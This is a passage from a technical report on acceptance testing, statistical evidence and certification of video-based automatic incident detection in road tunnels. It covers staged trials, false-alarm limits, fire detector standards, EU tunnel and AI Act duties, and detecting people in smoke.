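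Mean detection delay = (1/n) Σ (time of alarm − start of incident), over the n detected incidents

The owner decides whether mislabelled alarms count as true or false. Suppose 100 incidents produce 85 correct alarms, 8 mislabelled ones and 7 misses. If the mislabelled alarms count as true, the detection rate is 93%. If they count as false, the first formula excludes them and the rate is 85/92, or 92%, although 15 incidents produced no correct alarm. An owner whose response depends on the type of incident should count them as both false alarms and misses, which gives 85%.

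The false alarm share is of little use in a closed tunnel because the tester decides how many incidents there are. Two false alarms alongside 68 successful staged stops give a share of 3%, but two on a day with one real breakdown give 67%. The false alarm frequency does not depend on the number of incidents.

The owner's engineer or the contractor classifies the alarms during the tests. A contractor has an interest in the result, so the owner should at least keep the recordings and check a sample of them.

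### Target values and the operators' workload

CETU leaves the exact targets to each tunnel owner but gives the usual ranges. The required detection rate is generally between 80 and 98%. The maximum false alarm frequency is between 0.025 and 0.150 per camera per day for each type of incident, and the maximum delay is between 2 and 20 seconds.

The words "per type of incident" make a large difference. In a tunnel with 100 cameras that detect four types of incident, the two limits allow:

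100 × 4 × 0.025 = 10 false alarms a day

100 × 4 × 0.150 = 60 false alarms a day

Sixty alarms a day is one every 24 minutes. CETU therefore advises owners to base the limit on the total number of alarms that operators can handle from all the tunnels reporting to their control room. If the operators can handle ten a day and the room receives alarms from 400 cameras, the limit for each of four alarm types is 10/1,600, or about 0.006 per camera per day, a quarter of the strictest value in the usual range.

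The ranges probably come from manufacturers. The 2015 document from CETU has a table of manufacturers' figures for good lighting and a good video signal:

| Incident | Detection rate | False alarms per camera per day | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | Over 98% | 0.05 | Under 12 s |
| Congestion | Over 97% | 0.025 | Under 10–20 s |
| Smoke | Over 95% | 0.05 | Under 10 s |
| Wrong-way vehicle | Over 90% | 0.05 | Under 2–5 s |
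| Pedestrian | Over 90% | 0.05 | Under 10 s |
| Slow vehicle | Over 90% | 0.15 | Under 5–10 s |
| Object on the road | Over 80% | 0.05 | Under 20 s |

The ranges in the new guide run exactly from the lowest to the highest value in each column. If the ranges come from these values, they reflect what suppliers thought achievable ten years ago in good conditions. They are a workable basis for a contract, but they do not show how quickly an operator has to know about a fire and do not apply to a dark or smoky tunnel.

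The table also shows how many false alarms each extra function adds. All seven together would produce 42.5 false alarms a day in a tunnel with 100 cameras. Detecting slow vehicles, which owners rarely ask for, would produce 15 of these, so leaving it out would cut the total by more than a third.

### Closed tunnel, tuning in traffic, final validation

The first stage in the CETU programme takes place in the closed tunnel. After checking that the equipment works, the testers stage each type of incident and compare the results with the contract's requirements. Nobody may adjust the detection settings during these tests, and if the contractor later changes anything on a camera, the testers must repeat all of that camera's tests. If the results are good enough, the owner takes over the system, on condition that it passes the final stage.

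In the second stage, the contractor tunes the system in real traffic, mainly to reduce false alarms. This usually takes three months but can take six. In the third stage, the tunnel closes again, and the testers stage incidents to check how the tuned system performs.

The third stage is necessary because tuning can invalidate the results of the first. A contractor can cut false alarms by raising the confidence threshold, waiting longer before an alarm or masking a bright patch near the portal, but each of these changes may make the detector miss incidents it previously detected. Retraining the network, as Lee and Shin did in their field trial, carries the same risk. The 2015 document had only two stages and ended with the tuning in traffic.

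Traffic provides plenty of data on false alarms. Over 90 days, 100 cameras record 9,000 camera-days, enough for 450 false alarms of each type at a rate of 0.05 per camera per day. However, the contractor keeps changing the system, so only data from after the last change apply to the final version. If that change comes two weeks before the end, 1,400 camera-days remain, with about 70 expected false alarms of each type. That is enough to judge the tunnel as a whole but not individual cameras, which would average less than one each. Tuning from April to June would also miss the low winter sun at the portals, whereas six months from one solstice to the next would cover the full range of the sun's height.

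Misses are much harder to count in traffic because they leave no alarm or saved clip. An operator may notice one by chance, or another device, such as a smoke meter, may reveal it. CETU also describes having someone watch one or more weeks of continuous recordings, but says this is rarely practicable. One week from 100 cameras is 16,800 hours of video, and under the 2015 document, at least two people should watch each camera. Instead, operators usually write down every error they notice during an audit lasting a few weeks. The evidence for the detection rate therefore comes almost entirely from the staged incidents.

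### Stopped cars, pedestrians and objects

For the stopped-vehicle test, CETU asks for one white car and one dark car. The driver approaches at more than 30 km/h, stops and waits for twice the detection time in the contract. The driver repeats this in the near, middle and far parts of each camera's view and in every lane, and also stops at emergency exits, safety recesses and lay-bys. The system passes a trial if the alarm comes within the time limit.

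In a tunnel with two lanes, two cars and three positions make 12 stops per camera, or 600 for 50 cameras. At one minute each, that is ten hours of closure for one type of incident, and CETU recommends repeating the tests. Its example results come from a smaller campaign:

| Test | Detected | Rate | Required | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 68 of 68 | 100% | 92% | 7.2 s |
| Pedestrian on the pavement | 55 of 59 | 93% | 75% | 6.4 s |
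| Slow vehicle | 15 of 21 | 71% | 92% | 5.8 s |
| Fire | 28 of 33 | 85% | 80% | 6.5 s |

With 12 stops per camera, 68 stops would be enough for only five cameras. The slow-vehicle test failed despite having the shortest mean delay, which excludes the six vehicles that the system never detected. The combined detection rate for the four tests, 166/181 or 92%, hides this failure. The guide's model table for contracts allows either an overall target or one for each incident type, and a target for each type is safer.

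Readers of the results also need to check the time limit. In a separate example sheet, a stopped car detected after 25 seconds is counted as a success, but it would be a miss under the 15-second limit in the summary above, and even under the usual maximum of 20 seconds.

For the pedestrian test, one person walks the whole length of the tunnel without stopping, once along each lane and pavement where the detection function is active. CETU considers an extra walk along an irregular path desirable. The test does not require anyone to stand still, sit or lie on the road.

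A walk of this kind can miss gaps in coverage. The rule of twenty times the mounting height applies to stopped vehicles. For pedestrians and objects, the 2015 CETU document allows only ten times, or 50 metres for a camera 5 metres up. If these cameras are 80 metres apart and face the same way, each leaves 30 metres in which it may not detect a person. The walker triggers an alarm on every camera by passing close to it, so the test succeeds. But someone who gets out of a car in those 30 metres and stays beside it may never trigger one. Having a person stand still at the far end of each camera's view would expose the gap.

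The object test uses one light and one dark object, each about half a cubic metre in volume, typically a cube with edges of 0.8 metres. Testers place them in every lane, in the near, middle and far parts of the view. This cube is larger than a washing machine, so passing is weak evidence that the system would detect a lost wheel or an exhaust pipe.

For the wrong-way test, a car drives against the normal direction through the whole tunnel, at between 30 km/h and the speed limit. CETU recommends testing congestion in real traffic because staging it takes many vehicles. It also advises against deliberately stopping a car in a queue because of the risk of a collision, so evidence on detecting such stops depends on incidents that happen to occur during tuning.

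### Cold smoke, warm smoke and flames

CETU offers three ways to test fire detection:

| Test | Source | Recommended number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cold smoke | Smoke machine, moved between safety recesses or carried on a vehicle at 5–15 km/h | One per camera, preferably three |
| Warm smoke | Tray of burning fuel, lit by trained professionals | Decided case by case |
| Flame | Flame generator on the road | One per camera, preferably three |

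Cold smoke is easy to produce but does not form layers as smoke from a fire does. Warm smoke flows more realistically but takes more equipment and preparation, which means fewer trials. The 2015 document suggested one trial every 300 metres. With cameras 80 metres apart, that is roughly one trial for every four cameras.

The smoke density that should trigger an alarm is unclear. The 2015 document from CETU sets the threshold at an extinction coefficient K of "12 m⁻¹", which by the 3/K rule would mean a visibility of 25 centimetres. The intended value is almost certainly 0.012 per metre, or a visibility of 250 metres. A footnote equates the threshold with a contrast loss of more than 30% over more than 20% of the image. This fits the lower value, because at K = 0.012 an object 30 metres away keeps exp(−0.36), or 70%, of its contrast.

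Smoke this thin is a sensible threshold for an early warning, but a person 60 metres away would still keep about half their contrast, so a system could pass the smoke test before the smoke seriously obstructed its view. The new guide replaces the figures with a "significant" loss over a "significant" part of the image, so the contract has to specify numbers. The test procedure also does not require anyone to measure K, which makes smoke results from different tunnels hard to compare.

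### Conditions missing from the tests

None of these tests requires the system to detect a person or a car through smoke, which is the most important gap for this subject. In the smoke tests the system has to detect the smoke itself, and the pedestrian and vehicle tests take place in clear air. An owner could add a combined test at little cost, since the smoke machine and the car are already in the tunnel.

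Testing one detection function at a time, with the others switched off, also prevents most mislabelling. If slow-vehicle detection is off, the system cannot report a pedestrian as a slow vehicle. The detection rate for pedestrians may therefore be lower in service, when both functions are on, than in the test.

The ventilation is also unusual. CETU has the testers block the automatic start of smoke extraction and, if they have only one smoke machine, keep the air speed below 2 metres per second, because a machine with a constant output makes thinner smoke in faster air. Smoke with K = 0.04 at 1 metre per second would have a K of only about 0.01 at 4 metres per second. But these settings mean that the test covers the conditions in which smoke is easiest to detect. In the Canadian tests, faster air generally delayed the detection of fires behind a vehicle. A separate run with extraction enabled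 would show whether the fans start as intended and how well the cameras work with the fans running.

The cars in the tests are in better condition than many cars that break down. Their headlights and sidelights are on, and the testers check that the brake lights work. A car with a flat battery or an electrical fault may have no lights on. The vehicle tests use only cars, and the road is otherwise empty, so no lorry hides the stopped car.

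CETU compares the average detection rate over all cameras with the contract target, which can hide a camera that does not work. With 50 cameras and 12 stops for each, one camera could miss all 12 stops and the tunnel could still score 588/600, or 98%. That would meet even the highest of the usual targets, although perhaps 60 to 100 metres of road would have no working detection. CETU recommends a summary for each camera to find such faults. Owners could also write a minimum for each camera into the contract.

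### How many trials a claim needs

A detection rate from a few dozen trials is uncertain even if the conditions are realistic. If a system detects each incident with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it detects all n is pⁿ. To claim a rate of at least p with 95% confidence after n trials without a miss, this chance must be no more than 5%:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p

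For p = 0.98, this gives −2.996 / −0.0202 = 148.3, or 149 trials. If the system misses one incident, the tester has to use the binomial formula and needs considerably more trials:

| Claimed detection rate | Trials with no miss | Trials with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 98% | 149 | 236 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The last row is not feasible with staged tests. At one trial a minute, 2,995 trials would take 50 hours, and a single miss would add another 29 hours.

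By the same method, the 68 successful stops in the example support a detection rate of at least 95.7%, above the required 92%. The fire result is much weaker, because detecting 28 of 33 fires is compatible with a true rate as low as 71%, and the contract requires 80%. With 33 trials and a pass mark of 80%, a system that detects only 75% of fires would pass about one time in four, and one that detects exactly 80% would fail half the time.

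A stricter pass mark protects the owner but can reject good systems. A system that detects 99% of incidents has only a 22% chance of completing 149 trials without a miss. A contract should therefore fix the number of trials and permitted misses in advance. The calculation no longer holds if the contractor may repeat the tests until the system passes.

It also assumes that the trials are independent, which repeats on one camera are not. Suppose a bracket hides part of the far lane from a camera. If the system misses a dark car there once, it will probably miss the same car again two minutes later, with the same lamps, angle and software. For n trials in groups of m repeats, a common approximation for the equivalent number of independent trials is:

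n(eff) = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the results of repeated trials on the same camera. With three trials on each of 50 cameras and ρ = 0.5, the 150 trials carry as much information as 75 independent ones. If all of them succeed, they support a rate of 96%, compared with 98% for 150 independent trials. If ρ = 1, they carry as much information as 50 independent trials and support a rate of 94%. A tester cannot estimate ρ from a perfect result, because there are no misses to show whether misses cluster by camera.

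Trials that cover every camera may still all involve the same two cars, the same pedestrian in the same coat and the same dry night. If the system has difficulty with motorcycles or a wet road, another hundred stops by the same car on a dry road will not reveal it. Repeat trials are more useful if each one changes a condition, such as the vehicle, the clothing, the lighting level or the exact position.

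### PIARC's advice and a draft test code from Guangdong

PIARC's tunnel manual gives no numerical detection targets and no procedure for staged tests. Like the French guide, it advises owners to detect only the types of incident they really need to, and warns that commissioning and calibration can take several months in operation. It also stresses that the detection time chosen strongly affects both accuracy and false alarms, so a test result applies only to the detection time used.

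One camera can cover about 100 metres, but PIARC recommends spacing cameras 50 to 80 metres apart so that neighbouring cameras can take over if one fails. The French list of staged incidents does not include a test of this. A tester could disconnect one camera, stop a car in its area and check that a neighbouring camera raises the alarm.

In China, the highway society of Guangdong province has drafted a test code for video detection in expressway tunnels, 广东省公路学会's *高速公路隧道交通事件视频检测系统测试规程*. It too has three stages, but they differ considerably from the French ones. The first uses a test tunnel, a closed section of a working tunnel or standard video clips, with at least 50 valid simulations of each type of incident. These are the limits:

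| Incident | Missed incidents | Correct alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle, pedestrian or motorcycle | At most 2% | At least 95% | At most 10 s |
| Fallen object | At most 2% | At least 85% | At most 60 s |
| Smoke | At most 2% | At least 90% | At most 90 s |
| Congestion | At most 2% | At least 90% | At most 30 s |

On paper, these detection targets are stricter than the French ones on the size of fallen objects but looser on smoke. The smallest object the system must detect is a cube with 20-centimetre edges, whose face has one sixteenth the area of the French cube's, though the system has a minute to find it. It has 90 seconds to detect smoke, compared with the French maximum of 20.

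Fifty trials are too few to establish a miss rate of 2%. One miss in 50 would meet the limit, but it is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 9%. The trials also avoid difficult conditions. The draft requires at least 50 lux and advises against testing in heavy fog or thunderstorms. The French guide allows tests at the tunnel's lowest lighting level and recommends testing at the portals in daytime to include sunlight and wet roads.

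The limits on false alarms are hard to compare because the Chinese draft sets a minimum share of correct alarms and counts repeated alarms as errors. (Its formula divides by the wrong alarms alone, which must be a slip, since its written definition divides by all alarms.) At a frequency of 0.05 per camera per day, a tunnel with 100 cameras would have five false stopped-vehicle alarms a day, and would need 95 correct ones a day to reach the draft's minimum of 95%. In a tunnel with one breakdown a day, the draft would allow only one false or repeated alarm every 19 days.

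The second stage uses only real incidents in a working tunnel. It lasts at least 12 months so that it covers all seasons, which three months of tuning cannot do. Systems from at least three manufacturers run side by side, and the testers assume that the incidents correctly reported by at least one system are all the incidents that occurred. This saves them from watching thousands of hours of video, but incidents that every system misses are not counted. Suppose there are 100 incidents, five of them hidden from every system by smoke, and the systems together find the other 95. A system that found 93 would have a measured miss rate of 2/95, or 2.1%, although it really missed 7%. The error is largest in conditions that are difficult for all cameras.

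In the third stage, people check at least 15 hours of recorded video a month for about six months, preferably from peak hours and several randomly chosen cameras. If 15 hours is the total for all cameras, six months give 90 hours, or 3.75 camera-days. A tunnel with 50 cameras and one incident a day has one incident per 50 camera-days, so the sample would contain 0.075 incidents on average. Choosing peak hours would raise this average somewhat, but in most tunnels the checkers would probably see no incidents and could not calculate a miss rate.

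## Product approval, safety standards and law

When a supplier calls a detection system "certified", the word can mean four different things. A laboratory may have approved the product, the tunnel owner may have accepted the installation, engineers may have set out in a safety case why the system is safe for a particular use, or the manufacturer may have declared that it complies with the law. A system can pass one of these checks without the others, and they treat poor visibility differently:

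| Meaning | Who tests or judges | What they examine | Degraded visibility covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type approval | An independent laboratory | Samples of a product | Usually low light and a dirty or blocked lens |
| Acceptance | The owner, its engineer or the contractor | The system installed in one place | Whatever the contract lists |
| Safety case | The developer, ideally with an independent assessor | A reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use | Every condition that the stated use includes |
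| Legal conformity | The manufacturer, an approved body or a public authority, depending on the law | Compliance with legal duties | Often a general duty without a figure |

Under the product schemes discussed below, laboratories test complete devices. No scheme approves an object detector on its own, because whether a trained network finds a person also depends on the camera, the light, the confidence threshold and the alarm rule. Even testing the complete device may be too narrow, according to *Video Fire Detectors and Detection Systems* (2021), a guide from the FIA, a British fire industry association. The guide treats the surroundings as part of the detector. White smoke in front of a white wall, for instance, is almost impossible to detect.

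### Test fires for video fire detectors

A video fire detector analyzes camera images for smoke or flames. Two standards set out how laboratories test these products: FM 3232, from the certification arm of the US insurer FM, and the international standard ISO 7240-29.

FM Approvals' *Examination Standard for Video Image Fire Detectors for Automatic Fire Alarm Signaling* (2023) requires four smoke tests, with burning paper, burning wood, a flammable liquid and smouldering material. It also requires four flame tests:

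- a pan of heptane measuring 30 by 30 centimetres
- a pan of alcohol of the same size
- a methane flame one metre high
- two burning cardboard boxes filled with paper

The manufacturer declares the shortest and longest distances at which its product detects each of these flame fires, and the laboratory checks both. The product must raise the alarm within 30 seconds. Two approved products can have very different ranges, so a buyer has to read the declared distances as well as the certificate. The standard requires "consistent" alarms but doesn't specify a number of trials for the flame tests, so passing them does not establish a detection rate.

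ISO 7240-29 distinguishes between detectors for smoke (Type A), for flames (Type B) and for both (Type AB). According to FIA, the 2017 version requires a Type A detector to respond to smouldering wood, glowing cotton, the black smoke of decalin (a liquid fuel), and burning polyurethane and heptane. A Type B detector must respond to burning wood, polyurethane and methylated spirit. For ranges above 9 metres, the laboratory moves the fires from a test room to a larger space and specifies the amount of fuel instead of measuring the smoke at the ceiling. FIA notes that nobody had yet shown that this makes the fires repeatable, which was one reason the 2017 text was published only as a technical specification.

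The current edition of ISO's *Fire detection and alarm systems* (2024) is a full standard from January 2024. It covers visible-light detectors "in and around buildings". That description doesn't fit a road tunnel well, and the standard can serve only as guidance for thermal cameras. A separate North American standard, UL's *Video and Thermal Image Detectors for Fire Alarm Systems* (2024), includes thermal cameras, according to its title. According to FIA's *Video Fire Detection Systems* (2024), British experts voted against the latest ISO revision, and it is unlikely to become a British Standard.

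A research project by FIA and the British laboratory BRE shows how hard it is to design a fair smoke test. The results depended heavily on the background and on the strength and angle of the light. The researchers had to test at night, avoid windy days and build a box around the fire to keep reflections of the flames off the background. The detectors found small volumes of rising smoke in 58% of tests on average when the smoke contrasted with the background, and in about 52% when the colours were similar. FIA argues that traditional detectors would probably have missed such small fires too. That is a reasonable defence of the products, but it also means that passing a test with a larger fire is little evidence that a detector can find the thin smoke of an early one.

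All these tests treat smoke or flame as the target, so they do not cover people hidden by smoke.

### Lamps, dirt and a month in an office

FM 3232 tests for false alarms with arc welding, a 1,500-watt heater and three kinds of lamp, plus direct and reflected sunlight if the product is for outdoor use. The detector must not raise an alarm at these sources alone, but must still detect a test fire in front of them. Without the second requirement, a manufacturer could pass by making the detector ignore every bright object.

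The ISO standard lists more light sources, but tests with many of them are optional. Its contents list includes mandatory tests with fluorescent, metal halide and halogen lamps and with a flashing LED beacon. Tests with rotating and xenon beacons, sodium lamps, xenon discharge lamps and arc welding are optional. Sodium lamps have lit many road tunnels, and flashing lights on service vehicles were among the causes of false alarms in the Lincoln Tunnel. A tunnel owner should therefore ask which optional tests a product has passed.

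FM also runs one detector at its highest sensitivity for at least 30 days and allows no false signals. By the formula used earlier for camera-days, 30 days is just long enough to rule out a rate above 0.1 false alarms a day with 95% confidence. But the test is weak evidence about false alarms in a tunnel, because it takes place in clean, office-like air without headlights, exhaust fumes or low sun.

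Both standards deal with poor images mainly by requiring a fault signal. FM 3232 requires the detector to report a loss of contrast or clarity but does not specify how large the loss must be. The ISO standard includes tests with a blocked lens, an out-of-focus lens and simulated dirt. In the 2017 version, the laboratory dirties the lens until the detector is about to report a fault, then checks that the time to alarm has changed by a factor of no more than 1.6. A detector that takes 20 seconds to raise an alarm with a clean lens could therefore take 32 seconds with a dirty one, give no fault signal and still pass.

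FM 3232 lets the manufacturer set the minimum and maximum light levels, which the instructions must state. The 2017 ISO version required detectors to work from 15 to 10,000 lux, but FIA points out that its test for outdoor models used 20,000 lux, which contradicts that upper limit. The 2024 edition still has tests for minimum, maximum and uneven light. The proof, ISO's *Fire detection and alarm systems* (2023), now allows laboratories to vary the background lighting in the fire tests instead of switching between a dark and a light background.

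### From an approved product to an installed system

An approved camera may still not work as installed. A companion specification, ISO/TS 7240-30, covers design and installation. Its current edition, ISO's *Fire detection and alarm systems* (2022), is under review. It requires an on-site performance test and calls for an independent party to certify the finished system. FIA considers this independent certification unsuited to the British market.

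Its rules on lighting matter for tunnels, where a fire can cut the power to the lamps. If video is the only fire detector, the necessary light must always be available, with an interruption of at most 30 seconds when the mains fail. If video only supplements another detector, there is no lighting requirement. An owner who uses cameras to find people and a heat cable to detect fires could therefore comply and still lose sight of the people when the lamps go out.

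*Tunnel Fire Detection and Warning Systems* notes that FM and UL have both approved some cameras, but still recommends that the project team test the system and review the approvals with the authorities. It warns that ordinary traffic cameras with image analysis do not count as an automatic fire detection system, although they are very useful for confirming a fire. A tunnel may therefore need an approved fire detector in addition to its automatic incident detection system, even if that system's software has a smoke function.

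Later software changes can invalidate an approval. FM requires a new release number for every change to the main software and allows only the manufacturer or its agents to alter it. Users may adjust password-protected site settings. The confidence threshold could count as such a setting, but retraining the network on a tunnel's own false alarms, as Lee and Shin did, would produce software different from the version the laboratory tested.

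### Machines that stop when they cannot see

Factories have long used sensors to stop a machine when someone comes too close. The IEC 61496 series of standards covers these devices, and two technical specifications from 2022 deal with cameras. IEC TS 61496-4-2 covers devices that monitor a known pattern, for example on the floor, and react when something covers part of it. IEC TS 61496-4-3 covers pairs of cameras that measure the distance to whatever is in view. Neither method requires a neural network trained to recognize people.

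If smoke hides the pattern, a device that uses the pattern method can no longer confirm that the area is empty, so it stops the machine, just as it would for a person. In the same smoke, an object detector returns fewer boxes, which looks like an empty area. The pattern method therefore causes more unnecessary stops. A factory can usually tolerate them, but a busy tunnel could not close every time a lorry gave off some smoke.

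IEC TS 62998-1 (2019) covers sensors that protect people but do not fit an existing product standard, including combinations of sensors and outdoor use. Manufacturers have to analyse how conditions such as fog, rain and dust affect detection, and state the limits within which the sensor is dependable enough for its safety task. Requiring manufacturers to state these limits suits cameras in smoke better than a fixed list of test fires, but the standard does not supply the limits, so someone still has to measure them. IEC TS 62998-3 (2023) adds guidance on sensor technologies and algorithms.

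For mobile machines in the EU, the legal duties come from the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. A driverless machine has to work in an enclosed, protected area or carry devices that detect people and obstacles nearby. Software sold separately can also count as a safety component under the regulation. This is the closest these laws come to approving a detector alone, but the assessment would still concern a particular safety function, and therefore the cameras and conditions the software is meant for.

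Manufacturers must involve an independent body in assessing safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Whether this includes a network that stops learning before sale is debatable. If such a network is not included, the manufacturer may in some cases assess its own product, provided that it follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. The regulation sets no general visibility figure, so the manufacturer of a machine for smoky or dusty places must derive one from the machine's risk assessment. These rules do not cover a fixed camera that monitors road traffic, because it is not part of a machine.

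### Road vehicles in fog and at night

A camera that works as designed can still miss a pedestrian in fog. Car engineers address such hazards under ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", while ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken chip. Under ISO 21448, the developer looks for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn a weakness of the system into dangerous behaviour. These could include low sun, dense fog or reflective clothing. The developer then changes the system, restricts its use, or shows by analysis and tests that the remaining risk is acceptable.

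ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Testing known hazardous scenarios can reduce the risk they pose, but finding unknown ones takes varied driving, simulation and records from service. The same method would help with a tunnel camera, although the standard applies only to road vehicles. A list of triggering conditions for a tunnel might include a person sitting behind a moving plume of smoke, which the usual acceptance tests leave out.

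ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this work to AI in vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which means it has not gone through the full process for an international standard. It covers the training data, the weaknesses of a network's output and the argument that links test results to safety. A developer using it would have to explain why the test images represent conditions on the road and how the rest of the vehicle handles the remaining errors, so a high mAP alone would not be enough. Neither document sets a pass mark for fog.

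The US rule FMVSS 127, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is much more specific. It requires automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the main requirements are that the car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). In the dark tests, ambient light may not exceed 0.2 lux, far darker than the 15 lux in the 2017 fire detector specification, so the car depends on its own headlamps.

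The rule sets a measured level of performance in darkness but not in smoke. Its test procedure excludes precipitation, as well as fog, smoke or ash that affects visibility. The car must warn the driver of a malfunction, including reduced performance caused by an obstructed sensor, but the rule sets no level of performance for a blocked camera.

The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles, and NHTSA can test them afterwards. This differs from European type approval, where a public authority has to approve a model before sale.

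The rule's text and dates have changed several times since NHTSA adopted it in May 2024. In November 2024, NHTSA clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian, but it rejected carmakers' other requests. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) then delayed this amendment's effective date. A trade association has challenged the rule in court, but the case has been on hold since February 2025.

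On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until 1 September 2032. The proposal would also clarify the tolerances for test speeds and add a procedure for checking the malfunction warning. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests of 2025 model-year cars, which had difficulty at high speeds and in low light. The document is a proposal, although the headline of FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* presents the change as settled.

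Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the agency's concern that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. The insurers' night-time tests partly support their case because one car already did well, although the tests did not cover the full rule.

### What tunnel law requires

The EU tunnel directive, 2004/54/EC, applies to road tunnels longer than 500 metres on the trans-European network. Tunnels with a control centre must have video monitoring and a system that automatically detects traffic incidents, fires or both. A control centre is compulsory for tunnels longer than 3,000 metres with more than 2,000 vehicles per lane a day.

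The directive does not set a detection rate, a maximum delay or a visibility level. Read literally, it would allow a system that detects stopped vehicles but neither smoke nor pedestrians. French law repeats the directive's requirement, and a separate French instruction for new tunnels on the national network makes automatic incident detection compulsory wherever staff monitor the tunnel. CETU notes that this instruction does not name the incidents to detect either. Compliance with these rules is therefore weak evidence that a system performs well, and the owner has to put the missing figures into the contract.

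The directive does allow for a reasoned argument about safety. Before a tunnel opens, its manager must compile safety documentation, including an investigation of possible accidents, and the responsible authority must authorise the opening. The tunnel must then be inspected at least every six years. These duties do not specifically cover people hidden by smoke, but an authority could ask how the operator would find them and what tests support the answer.

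Privacy law limits the evidence that an owner can keep. According to CETU, French tunnel operators may store video for at most one month, and only authorised staff may access it. A tester who wants to check months of recordings has to score them as they come in or find another legal basis for keeping them. Suppliers also have to consider data protection when they train a network, because the French data protection authority considers that a model that has memorised personal data can fall under the EU's privacy rules.

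### Tunnel incident detection under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for this group.

It is not certain that the group includes AID, because the Act does not mention tunnels. The text adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The explanatory part of the Act describes such components in infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. AID fits this description fairly well, because its purpose is to detect danger and cars can drive through a tunnel without it. The Act's examples include water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in data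 centres, which, like AID, warn of a problem instead of removing it.

AI-based AID seems likely to count as high-risk when operators rely on it to find incidents. The Act exempts some listed systems that do not pose a significant risk, such as those that carry out a preparatory task for a human assessment. A supplier could argue that AID qualifies because it only informs an operator, who makes the decision. This argument is stronger for false alarms than for missed incidents. An operator can reject a false alarm, but with 50 or more cameras to watch, nobody may look at the one that raised no alarm. A supplier that considers its system exempt has to document its reasons before putting the product on the market.

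The Act may not cover older analysers, such as those that compare brightness along fixed lines. It defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output, and its explanatory text excludes programs that only follow rules written by people.

For a high-risk system, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, but it gives no figures. The main duties that bear on poor visibility are:

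- testing against measures and thresholds set in advance and suited to the system's purpose
- using data that reflect the setting in which the system will work
- making the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its surroundings
- stating its accuracy in the instructions, along with foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it

Smoke is a foreseeable circumstance in a tunnel. A supplier that declares a 98% detection rate from tests in clear air and does not mention smoke would have trouble meeting the last duty. It could comply by stating that the system does not reliably detect people when visibility falls below a certain level. The owner would still have to decide whether the system is suitable for the tunnel.

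Suppliers of traffic systems assess their own compliance, without an independent body. A declaration under the Act will therefore mean that the supplier has prepared the required documents and takes responsibility for them, not that a laboratory has tested the detector in smoke. The owner also has duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent staff to oversee the system. An owner that substantially modifies the system, for example by having the network retrained for another purpose, can also take on the supplier's duties.

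### One requirement from hazard to test

A worked example shows how these pieces fit together. Suppose a tunnel owner wants the system to find people on the road in smoke. The hazard is that a car hits someone who has left a stopped vehicle. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs this distance to stop:

s = 1.5 v + v² / (2 × 5)

This gives stopping distances of 83 metres at 80 km/h and 40 metres at 50 km/h. By the 3/K rule, visibility falls to 83 metres when the extinction coefficient K reaches 0.036 per metre. In thicker smoke, a driver at 80 km/h may see the person too late to stop. If the owner lowers the speed limit to 50 km/h in smoke and closes the tunnel when visibility drops below 50 metres, the system has to find people in smoke with a K of up to 0.06 per metre. Finding people in thicker smoke so that firefighters can rescue them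 would be a separate requirement.

The time limit follows from the traffic. At 1,200 vehicles an hour, one enters every three seconds. If the alarm takes 10 seconds and the operator needs 30 seconds to check it, about 13 more vehicles enter before the tunnel closes. A faster alarm would help only a little, so the owner might also lower the speed limit automatically as soon as the alarm sounds. The requirement could then read:

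*In smoke with K up to 0.06 per metre, the system raises a pedestrian alarm within 10 seconds for at least 90% of people standing, sitting or lying on the road. At the same settings, it gives no more than 0.05 false pedestrian alarms per camera per day. It warns the operator when the picture becomes too poor for this.*

The 90% figure is a choice about acceptable risk, and the owner has to justify it in the safety case. The owner might argue, for example, that smoke meters and the stopped-vehicle alarm would close the tunnel in most of the remaining cases.

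Before paying for tests, the engineers can check whether the cameras could meet the requirement. At K = 0.06, a person 60 metres away keeps exp(−3.6), or 2.7%, of their contrast. If the person differs from the road by 40 brightness levels in clear air, about one level remains, which is less than typical noise of two levels. The requirement is therefore unrealistic with cameras every 60 metres, all facing the same way.

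If cameras at both ends of each 60-metre stretch face each other, no point is more than 30 metres from the nearer camera. At 30 metres, 17% of the contrast remains, or nearly seven levels. The strip directly below each camera is still a problem, because only the camera at the other end can see it. A thermal camera might cover that strip, but not next to a hot wall. The requirement has therefore changed the installation's design before any detector testing.

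The remaining evidence comes from several kinds of test:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector finds people in different postures and clothing | The tunnel's own footage with rendered smoke and realistic noise, scored at the operating threshold |
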